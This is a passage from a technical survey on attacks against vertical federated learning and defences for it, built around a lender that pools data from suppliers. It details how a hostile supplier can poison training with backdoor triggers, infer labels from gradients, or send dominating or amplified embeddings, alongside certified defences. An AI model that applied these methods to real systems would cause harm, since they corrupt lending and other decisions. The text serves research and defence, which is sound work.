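Hammoudeh and Lowd use Weather and Ames as stand-ins for vertically partitioned data. However, the guarantee counts columns, and a random division ignores which columns come from the same supplier. Suppose a supplier provides five of 128 columns and the lender divides the columns at random among 21 submodels. The supplier's five columns have about a 65% chance of ending up in five different submodels. The supplier could then turn a 15 to 6 vote into 10 to 11, although the prediction's guarantee covers four columns. A supplier with 20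 columns would reach about 14 of the 21 submodels on average, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

A lender that knows which supplier each column comes from can avoid this by putting all of a supplier's columns in one submodel. If $S_t$ contains every column from source $t$ and no others, falsifying that source can change only submodel $t$'s vote. Corrupting $q$ sources changes at most $q$ votes, and the rest of the proof is the same as before. The guarantee $r = \lfloor g/2 \rfloor$ is now measured in corrupt sources, however many columns each supplies. The vendor with 300 embedding numbers would have one vote, the same as the phone company with two columns.

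But most lenders have few suppliers, and so would have few votes. To withstand one corrupt source, the winning label needs at least the following result:

| Sources | If ties favour the winner | If ties favour the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 0 | Impossible |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 3 to 0 |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 4 to 0 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 21 | 12 to 9 | 12 to 9 |

With two sources, only the label that wins ties can have a guarantee. If ties count as repayment, a corrupt source can't overturn a unanimous prediction of repayment, but it can overturn any prediction of default. A lender worried about fraudulent approvals would want approval to require both votes. One corrupt source could then block any applicant, but it couldn't get an applicant approved if the other source rejected them. The half-of-sources bound from the previous section applies under either rule, and the choice of rule only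 determines which kind of error an attacker can cause.

Sources also differ in how accurately their data predicts the outcome, which matters because a wrong vote cancels a right one. Suppose the bureau's submodel is right for 85% of borrowers and the submodels of four other suppliers are right for 60% each, with unrelated errors. The majority is then right for only 77%, worse than the bureau alone. Only 42% of predictions have at least four correct votes, which guarantees that the majority stays correct if one source is corrupted. If all five submodels were right for 85%, the majority would be right for 97%, and 84% of predictions would have that guarantee. Giving the bureau extra votes would raise accuracy in the first case, but it would also give a corrupt bureau more influence over the result.

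Separate submodels also miss patterns that involve more than one source. A loan of 15,000 euros is riskier for someone who earns 2,100 a month than for someone who earns 6,000, but the submodel trained on the lender's columns has only the loan amount, and the one trained on employer data has only the pay. In the extreme case, an outcome might depend on whether two yes-or-no columns from different sources agree, while neither column alone helps predict it. Both submodels would then do no better than chance, although a single model with both columns could be right every time.

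If the lender trusts its own records, it can recover some of these patterns. The proof only requires that each column an attacker might control goes to a single submodel. The lender can therefore add the loan amount and term to every supplier's submodel, including the one that sees monthly pay, and each corrupt supplier can still change only one vote.

Patterns that span two sources are harder to recover. With five sources, the lender could train a submodel on each of the ten possible pairs, but every source would then take part in four submodels. A corrupt source could change those four votes, which would reduce a unanimous vote to 6 to 4, tie a 9 to 1 vote, or reverse an 8 to 2 vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested overlapping sets of individual columns and found modest gains over a random division, up to 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 25 submodels. The gains shrank as the required guarantee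 grew, and at the largest guarantees the overlapping sets sometimes did worse than the random division.

The lender could use the same approach when its suppliers won't share raw data. It would train a small VFL model with each supplier separately and count each model's prediction as a vote, instead of joining all the embeddings in one top model. False embeddings from the phone company could then affect only the phone company's vote. A suspect supplier would also be easier to remove, because the lender could ignore its vote without retraining the other models. However, the gradients returned to the suppliers could still reveal the labels, and the lender would lose VFL's main attraction, a model that learns patterns across sources.

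### False labels

The guarantee so far assumes that the labels are correct. Every submodel trains on all of them, so a single false label could, in the worst case, change all $T$ votes and void the guarantee. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose two fixes in their supplement.

The first gives each submodel its own share of the rows as well as its own columns, so a false label reaches only one submodel. The same formula then covers the extended threat model, in which false labels also count toward the limit. With 50,000 borrowers and 21 submodels, however, each submodel would train on only about 2,400 rows.

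The second repair wastes less data. Each submodel gets its own columns for all the rows but the labels for only its share of the rows. It can use semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled examples. The guarantee is the same as with the first repair. Hammoudeh and Lowd do not determine which repair gives better results.

Both repairs need a safe way to assign rows. The paper defines the assignment rule as a function of a row's features and label. Read literally, this definition breaks the proof, because a supplier that changed one column could move rows between all the submodels. The lender should base the assignment on something no supplier controls, such as its own loan numbers.

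These repairs can protect against a few false labels, but not against a source that supplies the labels. The thermometer in the earlier weather example produced 100 false labels in 100 days, more than any guarantee from 21 submodels could cover.

### Guarantees from noise and sampling

RAB uses random noise to guarantee protection against changes of small combined size. It trains many models on noisy copies of the whole training table, so the noise masks a small enough change. Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast RAB's limit of about three pixels on CIFAR-10 with their own guarantee of at least 25 pixels for 41.0% of predictions. Those 25 pixels can be changed in all 50,000 training images, so the two describe this as protection against 1.25 million changed pixels.

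That number is correct, but the guarantee holds only if all the changes are at the same 25 positions. An attacker who changed one pixel in each of 26 images, at 26 different positions, would exceed it. This restriction suits an attack by a source but would make little sense for someone who inserts false images into a dataset.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with sampling. Each model trains on a random sample of rows, usually with noise added to the features. The paper assumes limits on the number of false training rows, the change to the features in each, the change to each label, and the change to the test record. Sampling helps because most models then receive only a few false rows. On a version of MNIST with only two digits, the method certified more than 45% of predictions against a backdoor in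 2% of the training rows. RAB could certify none once the share passed 0.5%.

A compromised source changes every row, so sampling no longer helps. With sampling alone, Rose and Oprea can certify a prediction only if the winner's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the chance that a sample contains a false row. When every row is false, that chance is 100%, so the lead would have to exceed 200 percentage points.

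Adding noise leaves a small guarantee. If every row can change by a distance of $\varepsilon$, a sample of $k$ rows can change by $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ in total. In one of their MNIST experiments, $k$ was 100 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if 99% of the models chose one of two labels, and the test record was genuine, the guarantee would cover changes only up to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.5 \times 2.33}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.12,$$

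where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% of a normal distribution in the upper tail. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1. The framework therefore allows for changes to every row, but only slight ones, and a source that made up its figures would easily exceed the limit.

Rose and Oprea also analyse a method by Saxena and colleagues, published in May 2026, that picks one group of training rows at random and adds noise to the test record. Its guarantee weakens as the share of groups with false rows increases, and disappears when a source falsifies a whole column.

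Limiting the number of changed features per row wouldn't solve this problem. Rose and Oprea's framework applies such a limit to each row separately, so it would have to allow for an attacker who changes one borrower's late bills and another's loan amount. The framework can't specify that the false columns are the same in every row, and feature partition aggregation relies on that fact to limit a source to one vote.

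## Experiments with a source that turns hostile at prediction time

Most VFL models don't cap each source's influence on the prediction, so one party's embedding can outweigh the rest. Researchers have tested how far a single party can exploit this when every party trains honestly and the attack starts only at prediction time. These attacks are all evasion attacks under the definitions given earlier, although one paper calls its method a backdoor.

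### Records that fix the prediction

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, studied what they call adversarial dominating inputs. An adversarial dominating input is a record from one party that fixes the joint prediction whatever the other parties send. If $x_A^*$ is the attacker's record, $x_B$ the other parties' part and $f$ the model's score, the definition is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_B}\big(f(x_A^*, x_B)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

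where the variance is over the other parties' normal records and $\epsilon$ is a small number. For their experiments, Pang and colleagues used a simpler test. A record dominates if the model gives the attacker's chosen label for at least 95% of the other party's test records. They also report results for a stricter threshold of 99%.

For example, suppose the lender's top model adds the four embeddings, and the lender approves anyone whose sum is below zero, which means a predicted default risk under 50%. The phone company's honest embeddings lie between −1 and 1. The other three add up to between −3 and 3, and to less than 2 for 95% of applicants. If the phone company sends −10 for everyone, no sum is above −7, no predicted risk is above 0.1%, and the lender approves every applicant. Sending −2 gets 95% of them approved. If the phone company has to stay within its usual range, the lowest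 it can send is −1, which gets approval only for applicants whose other embeddings add up to less than 1.

Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist for logistic regression and for a simple neural top model. A party whose weights aren't all zero can make its term as negative as it likes. The logistic function is almost flat there, and the neural model's activation function turns negative numbers into zero, so changes in the other party's term no longer matter. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this because every training record describes one real person, so there are no examples in which one party's numbers contradict everyone else's.

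In a larger network, the attacker has to search for such a record. The attacker starts with a normal record of its own and pairs it with 20 sample records from the other party. For each pair, it calculates a change that moves the prediction toward the target label and makes the output less sensitive to the other party's features, then adds that change to a running total. A small sample is enough because the changes for different records are similar. On MNIST, a combined change rebuilt from only its five main directions still dominated more than 80% of the other party's images.

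The attacker doesn't know the other party's model, so it estimates these sensitivities by comparing predictions for slightly different records. To get the records into the system, it needs accomplices whose data the other party holds. It also needs to see the joint predictions. Accomplices can easily upload altered pictures but would have trouble adjusting their credit files in small, exact steps.

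Pang and colleagues divided each dataset between two parties. The table gives the share of the attacker's test records that dominated at the 95% threshold. "Limited" means the attacker could change each feature only by an amount tied to its normal variation. In the last column, changes were also limited, but the attacker knew only the range of the other party's features and used 20 made-up records instead of real samples.

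| Dataset | Attacker's features | Other party's features | Unaltered records | Limited changes | Unlimited changes | Limited, no real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 634 from images | 1,000 from text | 0.0% | 40.0% | 45.2% | 14.9% |
| Credit | 13 columns | 10 columns | 25.0% | 54.1% | 99.0% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle | 9 columns | 9 columns | 0.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% | 57.2% |
| MNIST | Left half | Right half | 0.9% | 33.9% | 78.8% | 15.5% |
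| CIFAR-10 | Left half | Right half | 2.6% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 69.3% |

The results for Credit, a table of card holders in Taiwan, are weaker evidence than they look because a quarter of the unaltered records already dominated. Random values within the normal range dominated 52.7% of the time, nearly as often as the attack with limited changes. Pang and colleagues regard the unaltered dominating records as false positives, which are likely in a yes-or-no task. If a model predicts repayment for most people, many harmless records will seem to determine the prediction.

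On the image datasets, random values almost never dominated, so the attack itself must explain the results. Ordinary adversarial examples, which aim to change the prediction for one combined record, dominated only 3.4% of the time on average across six datasets, compared with 58.8% for dominating inputs when the attacker had exact gradients.

A supplier could have a financial reason to use dominating inputs even if it doesn't care who gets a loan, because some VFL schemes pay each party according to how much its data contributes to a prediction. Pang and colleagues estimated that these inputs would raise the attacker's share of the reward on NUS-WIDE from 49% to 86%.

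### How much of the data the attacker holds

A party can dominate without sending anything false. Pang and colleagues varied how many of the 28 columns in each MNIST image the first party held, and counted how many of its unaltered records dominated. The share rose from 0.9% with 14 columns to 5.8% with 16, 50.4% with 18 and 72.4% with 19. The model's accuracy stayed close to 98% throughout, so its owner could not have detected the problem from the usual test results.

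They recommend giving the parties similar numbers of features. That makes sense for strips of an image, but counting columns would mislead a lender. Four columns from a credit bureau may influence the prediction more than 40 from a phone company, and the lender can't make them less informative without losing accuracy.

Adding parties weakens the attack. In tests with exact gradients and limited changes, the success rate on MNIST fell from 34.5% with two parties to 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five, as the attacker's strip narrowed from 14 columns to 11 and then 8. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 98.9% to 51.2% and then 49.3%. With five parties and unlimited changes, the attack still succeeded 48.0% of the time on MNIST and 64.4% on CIFAR-10. Restricting each party to plausible values therefore helps most when no party holds much of the data, at least on MNIST. But under VFL, the lender can't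 enforce such a limit on features it never sees.

Pang and colleagues did not test tree-based models, but they expect a different pattern. A hostile party could steer any record that reaches one of its own questions in the tree, but it would have no influence on records that reach an outcome through the other parties' questions alone.

### Choosing which parties to corrupt

The attacker in *ADI* controls one fixed party. In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is an outsider who chooses which parties to target. This attacker can intercept and alter messages between the parties and the server, but only on a limited number of connections at once. The default was two connections, in systems with six to ten parties. Where the parties had equal shares of the features, two parties held between a fifth and a third of all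 features.

This attacker knows neither the model nor the test data in advance, but the server sends the predicted probabilities to every party, and the attacker can submit up to 2,000 altered embeddings per record. It can change each number in an embedding by at most 30% of the gap between the embedding's largest and smallest values. If those values are 1 and −1, the limit is 0.6.

For a given pair of connections, the attacker tries random changes and watches the predictions. Let $\eta$ be the current change to the embeddings and $L$ the loss, which is lower the closer the prediction is to the one the attacker wants. The attacker draws $n$ random vectors $\delta_j$, tests each at a small scale $\sigma$, and estimates the gradient as

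$$\nabla L(\eta) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\, L(\eta + \sigma\delta_j).$$

Directions that raised the loss get more weight in this average, so the attacker moves the opposite way and repeats.

The attacker must also choose which pair to use. Seven parties form 21 possible pairs, and the attacker can learn how well each one works only by using it. Yao and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the reward is the share of a batch of records that the attack changes successfully. A common method, Thompson sampling, keeps an estimate for each pair, draws a random value around each estimate, and picks the pair with the highest draw. The draws vary more for pairs with little data, so the method still tries them.

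Yao and colleagues shorten the search by having the attacker, after a warm-up period, ignore any pair whose best results so far average less than the typical result of the leading pair. They prove that the attacker then wastes only a bounded number of rounds on each pair that can't compete, whereas under plain Thompson sampling that number grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. In one test on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the attack first settled on an inferior pair. After 140 rounds it consistently chose parties 1 and 7, while plain Thompson sampling was still switching between pairs.

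Across six datasets, the attack produced the chosen label for 38% to 99% of records. The best pair did much better than the others, so a large part of the attacker's advantage came from knowing which parties to corrupt. An intruder at the phone company doesn't have this choice, so these results probably overstate what they could do. The results may be more accurate for someone who can pick which of a lender's suppliers to break into.

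Ordinary security measures would stop much of this. If each supplier signs its messages cryptographically, an outsider can't alter them in transit, although an intruder inside the supplier could still sign false ones. Two thousand requests about one applicant would also be easy to notice. Yao and colleagues assume that the system allows repeated requests in case messages get lost, but a lender could set a much lower limit.

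The attacks by Pang's and Yao's groups both require the attacker to see the predictions. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a supplier need not receive them. If a lender did not share its predictions, the attacker would have much less information, though accomplices could still report whether they got a loan.

### False embeddings after honest training

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that works without this feedback. The supplier follows the protocol throughout training and records the embeddings it sends. It knows the correct label for only one record in each class. Once the model is in use, the supplier replaces some of its embeddings with false ones.

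During honest training, a supplier's bottom model learns to produce embeddings that help separate the classes, so records with the same label tend to form clusters. The attacker uses the few examples whose labels it knows to match each cluster to a label, which is a simple form of label inference. It then finds the centre of the cluster for the label it wants and sends that centre as its embedding for a new applicant. This is like claiming that the applicant looks like a typical borrower who repaid.

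The centre alone may not outweigh the embeddings from several honest parties, so the attacker multiplies it by an amplification factor. Suppose the top model adds one number from each of four suppliers and approves an applicant if the total is positive. For an applicant who should be refused, the three honest suppliers each send −1. If the attacker sends 1, the typical value for good borrowers, the total is −2 and the applicant is refused. If it sends 4, the total is 1 and the applicant is approved. The factor has to exceed 3, the number of honest suppliers. Liu, Lou and colleagues likewise recommend a factor slightly above the ratio of honest to hostile parties, and found that the attack usually became less successful once the factor was more than twice that ratio. The attacker also adds a little random noise to avoid sending the same embedding every time.

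The table compares this attack with the best of three attacks that plant a trigger during training. One supplier was hostile in every test. The success rates cover all the records the attacker altered.

| Dataset | Suppliers | Labels inferred correctly | Success without a trigger | Best attack with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 55.2% | 94.0% | 2.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 4 | 51.4% | 86.1% | 11.6% |
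| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 20.7% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 4 | 21.0% | 88.5% | 4.9% |
| Criteo | 3 | 65.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker inferred only about a fifth of the labels correctly but still got the prediction it wanted 85% of the time. It can send an embedding typical of a different label without knowing the record's true label. But poor label inference matters if the attacker wants to change predictions for only one class, because it will often alter the wrong records.

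Criteo is the only ordinary table in this comparison, and its results don't distinguish the four attacks because all of them scored above 99%. The model may have been giving most records the target label anyway, in which case these scores overstate the attacks' effect. In the runs with triggers, it was right for more than 99% of the training records that had the target label, but its accuracy on the main task was only about 78%. Because there are only two labels, this suggests that nearly all its mistakes were records wrongly given the target label.

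Adding suppliers weakened the attack, but a single hostile supplier still succeeded for 70.8% of the records it altered with 28 suppliers on MNIST, and for 54.3% with 32 on CINIC-10. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points on MNIST. Systems that large would be unusual, since the survey by Liu and colleagues describes VFL as typically a collaboration between a limited number of organisations.

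With 31 honest suppliers, the recommended amplification factor would be more than 31. A lender that kept the embeddings from training could easily spot one 31 times longer than normal. With three honest suppliers, the factor is only slightly above 3, and an embedding amplified by that much is harder to tell from an unusual applicant's.

### Detecting and absorbing false inputs

Pang and colleagues tried several defences against dominating inputs. The simplest is to look for odd raw records, but a classifier trained to separate limited-change attacks from normal records scored only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering the local models' outputs worked better, with an accuracy of 60% to 85% at the 95% threshold on test sets that were half attacks. This detector needs known examples of both attacks and normal records to decide which clusters are suspicious. Even with 85% accuracy,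 it would give a lender many false alarms if only a few applications in 10,000 were fraudulent.

Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked records, barely helped. The attack's success rate fell from 98.9% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on Credit. The training used ordinary adversarial examples, so the model learned to resist a different attack.

Training the finished model further on dominating inputs was more effective. It stopped 64.2% of the inputs used in that training on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, and changed accuracy on normal data by less than one percentage point. But the authors think it would be hard to rule out new dominating inputs. They also point out that the extra training makes the model rely more on the honest party, so an intruder who later took over that party could dominate more easily. For example, a lender that gives the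 bureau more influence to guard against the phone company becomes more vulnerable to an attack on the bureau.

Developers can also search for weaknesses before a model goes into use. Pang and colleagues built a testing tool that repeatedly alters one party's records and keeps the changes that reduce the other party's influence. All the parties have to share a single number that measures this influence. Starting from 1,000 MNIST records, the tool found within 12 hours 113 that dominated at the 95% threshold.

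Yao and colleagues tested three defences on FashionMNIST. One adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over 100 noisy copies. Another uses dropout, which disables random parts of the top model so it doesn't depend too heavily on any one input. The third passes all the embeddings through an autoencoder, a network trained on clean embeddings to compress and rebuild them. It is meant to rebuild a false combination as something closer to an honest one.

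When the attacker could change each number by up to 10% of the embedding's range and only wanted to cause any wrong answer, noise and dropout made little difference, while the autoencoder cut the success rate by 35% to 72%. The 10% limit is a third of the default, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker that can send any numbers it likes.

Existing defences mainly look for misbehaviour during training, when the triggerless attacker does nothing wrong. Liu, Lou and colleagues report that eight such defences left the attack largely unaffected. Their own defence, designed for the prediction stage, struggled on the more complex datasets.

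### Models that fuse several sensors

Engineers met the same problem earlier in machines that combine several sensors. A self-driving car may use a camera and a laser scanner to locate the vehicle ahead. If both are accurate in the training data, a model that relies entirely on the camera does as well on that data as one that averages the two. If the camera's estimate is later off by 4 metres, the first model is off by 4 metres and the second by 2.

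Kim and Ghosh studied this in 2019 in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*. They showed that ordinary training does not guarantee robustness to one bad source, even in a linear model with shared information. One of their remedies is to corrupt the sources one at a time during training and minimise the worst result,

$$\min_f \max_k L_k(f),$$

where $L_k(f)$ is the model's error when only source $k$ is corrupted. They also designed a layer for combining the sources that is less sensitive to noise. Both made a detector of three-dimensional objects more robust to noise in one sensor while preserving its performance on clean data.

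This method protects against the kinds of corruption used in training. Simulating noise from a faulty camera is reasonable, but an attacker will look for values that the training didn't cover. Neither averaging nor spreading weight across columns protects against a false value of unlimited size.

Two years later, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, by Yang, Lin and colleagues, considered deliberate attacks. They found that an attack on one input could cause errors even when several other inputs were correct. Their defence looks for the input that is inconsistent with the others. During training, they replace one input with the corresponding input from another example, and a network learns to identify the replacement. The main model combines the inputs in several ways, each of which leaves one out. When the network flags an input, the model gives more weight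 to the combination without it. They reported better robustness than earlier methods in recognising actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment, with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

The defence assumes that honest inputs agree in ways a network can learn. A video of someone chopping vegetables should come with the sound of chopping. A borrower's phone bills and salary are much less closely linked, so swapping in another borrower's bills would rarely create an obvious contradiction. The redundancy requirement from the theory section applies here too.

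### Rebuilding the honest embeddings

CoPur, which Liu, Xie and colleagues presented in 2022, tries to correct false embeddings instead of leaving a party out. It assumes that only a few parties are corrupt, so most blocks of the combined embedding are genuine. It also assumes that the honest embeddings are redundant, meaning that a smaller set of underlying numbers determines all of them. A network learns this relationship from clean data.

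When a new set of embeddings arrives, CoPur looks for an honest-looking combination that differs from it in as few blocks as possible. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_z \sum_k \|h_k - D_k(z)\|_2,$$

where $h_k$ is the embedding from party $k$, $z$ is the set of underlying numbers, and $D_k(z)$ is the embedding that an honest party $k$ would send for them. The lengths in this sum aren't squared, so one large discrepancy is cheaper than it would be under ordinary least squares, and the solution tends to put all the disagreement on a few parties.

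Suppose three suppliers' honest embeddings are always $z$, $2z$ and $-z$, and the lender receives 0.5, 1.0 and 4. With $z = 0.5$, the first two match exactly and the third is off by 4.5. With $z = -4$, the third matches but the others are off by 4.5 and 9. The method picks $z = 0.5$ and replaces the false 4 with the correct value, −0.5, without knowing in advance which supplier was lying.

This fails for information that only one source holds, because the model would then need a second underlying number to describe the third supplier's data and could set it to match the false 4 exactly. The method can also identify the wrong supplier as compromised when one supplier's embeddings vary much more than the others', as can the faster method for sensors described earlier.

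Liu, Xie and colleagues proved that their method, CoPur, can recover the true embeddings under suitable conditions. In their experiments it outperformed earlier defences on NUS-WIDE and on ExtraSensory, a collection of sensor readings from phones and watches. The autoencoder in Yao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the strongest of the three defences they tried, uses a related idea. But the autoencoder rebuilds whatever it receives, without searching for a few corrupt blocks, so its failures don't show how CoPur would have done against the same attack.

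### How the experiments divide the data

Most of these experiments take data from a single origin and split it among the parties. Pang and colleagues gave each party half of a picture. Yao and colleagues divided pictures of clothes into seven strips and film reviews into groups of sentences. Liu, Lou and colleagues assigned columns to suppliers at random. Credit, the dataset closest to the lender's table, contains demographic details, payment histories and card bills for one group of customers. Dividing its columns may separate related figures that a real supplier would keep together.

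Some experiments divide the data more naturally. In NUS-WIDE, one party has features from images and the other has text. Pang and colleagues also tested a system in which one party holds photographs and the other asks questions about them. By making limited changes, the attacker could get a chosen answer to every question asked about a photograph for 10.9% of the photographs, compared with 0.8% when they were unaltered. ExtraSensory comes from real sensors, but people carry those sensors together, so their readings probably overlap more than data from a lender's suppliers.

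Artificially dividing pictures into strips probably makes the defences look better than they would be in practice, because neighbouring strips are similar and a network can often guess one from the next. A method that rebuilds a falsified strip in a picture of a coat may have little information to use when rebuilding a phone bill from a salary.

Attacks could be harder or easier when some parties' columns are more predictive than others'. A quarter of a handwritten digit strongly predicts which digit it is, so honest embeddings form clear clusters and the triggerless attack has a good target. If phone records only weakly predict default, the typical embedding for good borrowers might be 0.1 instead of 1. In the earlier example with three honest suppliers, the attacker would then need an amplification factor above 30 instead of 3. The resulting embedding would still be just over 3, but the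 lender could recognise it as far outside the phone company's normal range. A credit bureau with strongly predictive columns, however, might dominate the prediction far more easily than any party in an evenly divided experiment.

A lender can measure part of this risk on its own model. It can take the embedding a supplier sent for one past applicant, pair it with the other suppliers' embeddings for 1,000 other applicants, and count how often the model makes the same decision. It then needs to compare that figure with the model's overall approval rate. If the lender approves 90% of applicants anyway, an embedding that leads to approval 92% of the time has hardly any influence. If the model instead refuses 92% of the applicants paired with that embedding, the embedding nearly decides the outcome by itself.

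## Experiments with a source that corrupts the training data, and their re-test in 2026

A supplier that cheats during training can create a weakness in the model instead of having to find one in the finished model. In the earlier example, a phone column that copied the label during training led the lender's model to rely on that column alone. Experiments on real datasets have produced much the same effect by changing very few features.

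### One pixel in every image

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image. They wanted to let people publish photographs that others couldn't train on without permission, but a hostile source could use the same method.

For each of the ten labels, they chose one position and one colour and put that pixel into every training image with the label. All the aeroplanes might get a red pixel near the top left corner, and all the dogs a blue one near the bottom. They searched every combination of the 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. For each label, they picked the combination that differed most from the original pixels, relative to how much the difference varied between images. The search took about 30 seconds and didn't involve training a model.

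ResNet-18, a widely used network, classified 94.01% of ordinary test images correctly after training on the original images, but only 15.56% after training on the altered ones. Guessing would give 10%. Bigger networks did no better, with accuracy ranging from 14.7% to 21.8% across six sizes from 0.37 million to 146 million parameters. Yet the networks classified nearly 100% of the altered training images correctly, so an owner who tested on a held-out part of the same altered dataset would probably see nothing wrong.

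Altering the pixel left the rest of the picture intact. A network trained on the original images still labelled 99.52% of the altered versions correctly. The other networks did not use most of the picture because the pixel predicted the label perfectly and was easier to learn.

Someone who still controlled those pixels after training could also choose many of the model's answers. When Wu and colleagues took the change they had made to each image and added it to a different image, the network trained on altered images gave the label associated with the change 72.43% of the time.

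The attack changes one pixel in each image, but which pixel depends on the label, so it alters up to ten pixel positions across the training set. Under Hammoudeh and Lowd's definition, this is an attack of size ten at most. Their ensemble for CIFAR-10 had a median guarantee of 13 pixels, so it would still have classified at least half of the test images correctly.

Some common training techniques for images also reduce the damage. Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image, raised accuracy to 61.68%. RandAugment, which distorts images at random, raised it to 71.18%, and the two together raised it to 79.70%. But an attacker can counter this by altering more pixels. Accuracy under RandAugment was 46.45% with two altered pixels in each image and 33.51% with four. The nearest equivalent for a lender would be to hide random columns during training, but the experiment did not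 test this.

To place the pixels, the attacker has to know the label of every training image. A supplier that doesn't know the labels, such as the phone company, would first have to infer them.

### Inferring labels and planting a trigger

In VFL, a supplier can plant a backdoor without receiving any labels. It first infers which records share a label. During training, it adds a trigger to its embeddings for some of the records with the label it wants, and later adds the same trigger to its embeddings for any applicant it wants approved. The supplier can't change the labels, so adding the trigger to the records of borrowers who defaulted would teach the model to refuse any applicant whose embeddings contain it.

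Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Villain*, designed an attack that starts from one record whose label the supplier knows. For some other record, the supplier first sends its honest embedding and receives a gradient $g$. The next time that record comes up in training, the supplier sends the known record's embedding instead and receives a gradient $\hat g$. It infers that the two records share a label if

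$$\frac{\|\hat g\|}{\|g\|} \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \|g\| \le \mu,$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds. The method works because a large gradient indicates a large error, and sending an embedding typical of the wrong label usually increases the error.

Suppose the lender's top model adds up the embeddings, and those from the other suppliers sum to 0. The phone company knows that one borrower repaid, and its embedding for that borrower is −2. For a second borrower, who also repaid, it normally sends −1. The predicted risk of default is 0.27, which is also the size of the gradient. If it sends −2 instead, the gradient shrinks to 0.12. For a third borrower, who defaulted, it normally sends 1, and the gradient again has size 0.27. If it sends −2 instead, the predicted risk falls to 0.12, but because this borrower defaulted, the gradient grows to 0.88. In this simple model, the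 sign of the gradient would reveal the label anyway, but comparing sizes also works in larger models.

Each swap disturbs training slightly, so the attacker tries it only on records that a small classifier has picked out as likely matches. On CIFAR-10, this was 14 records in each batch of 128. The attacker applies the trigger, a fixed pattern of small additions and subtractions, to the numbers in the embedding that normally vary most, where the lender is least likely to notice it. The attacker also trains its bottom model at a higher learning rate, so that the top model comes to rely more on the attacker's embeddings.

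VILLAIN had a success rate of 98.68% on CIFAR-10 when two parties each held half of the features and 1% of the training records contained a trigger. It reached 97.84% on Bank Marketing and 100% on Give-Me-Some-Credit, two financial tables. The model's accuracy on normal records changed little. Weaker attacks that Bai's team ran for comparison scored as low as 9% and 12% on these tables, so VILLAIN's high success rates don't merely reflect the model's usual answer.

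A trigger in the raw data also worked. On the two financial tables, the smallest trigger, apparently a single column, succeeded 98.69% and 100% of the time.

VILLAIN became weaker as the number of parties grew. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 98.57% with four parties to 23.57% with 16. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, it fell from 89.55% with four parties, as in the lender's example, to 66.17% with six.

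The label inference may be just as worrying for a lender. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, 95.18% of the records that the attacker assigned to the target label really had it, though this figure doesn't account for records with that label that the attacker missed. In the earlier invented example, the phone column took over the model once it matched the label in more than 80% of the rows. A supplier that can't guess the outcomes from its own records might therefore get them from the gradients.

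In *BadVFL*, Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) assume that the attacker can collect extra labelled examples. The attacker trains a small classifier on its embeddings for these examples and uses it to label the real training records. It then chooses a source label and a target label, and adds a trigger to the raw features of some records. It trains its bottom model so that source-label records with the trigger get almost the same embeddings as target-label records. In a two-party test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with randomly chosen labels and reduced accuracy by 4%. With the best choice of labels, it succeeded 89% of the time and reduced accuracy by 5%.

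Naseri's team considers the extra examples realistic because an attacker can find more images of the same kinds of object. That is true of dogs and aeroplanes, but a phone company would need a list of people who had defaulted on similar loans, which it can't collect from the web.

### Suppliers that work together

*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, January 2025) describes an attack by several parties working together. In the main experiments, five of ten parties collude. They know the labels of fewer than 1% of the records and share their raw features with each other before training starts. Each trains a network to separate records with the target label from the rest, and they decide by majority vote which records to poison. In those records, they replace their real features with artificial ones that resemble those of the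 target label, and add a bright pattern as the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the target label for 93.95% of test records that had other labels. The attack depends heavily on cooperation. When each party used its own small trigger, the success rate was 98.79% with the vote and 34.45% without it. If all ten parties were equally informative, no defence could be guaranteed to recover the truth, because half of them are corrupt.

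The five parties do not need gradients to infer labels, so the lender can't stop them by adding noise to the gradients. When Lee and colleagues tested such noise on MNIST, it reduced their attack's success from 94.89% to 86.88% and VILLAIN's from 53.29% to 0.66%, with hardly any loss of accuracy. They conclude that the noise need not significantly affect the model's normal work, but in their CIFAR-10 runs with VILLAIN, it cut accuracy from 58.06% to 33.25%.

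Even without noise, VILLAIN succeeded 67.10% of the time on CIFAR-10 in their tests, compared with 98.68% in the original two-party experiment. BadVFL succeeded 36.45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points between runs. Two different attacks are called BadVFL. The one in this comparison relies on gradients and a single known record, so it is apparently the attack from *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), not the one by Naseri and colleagues.

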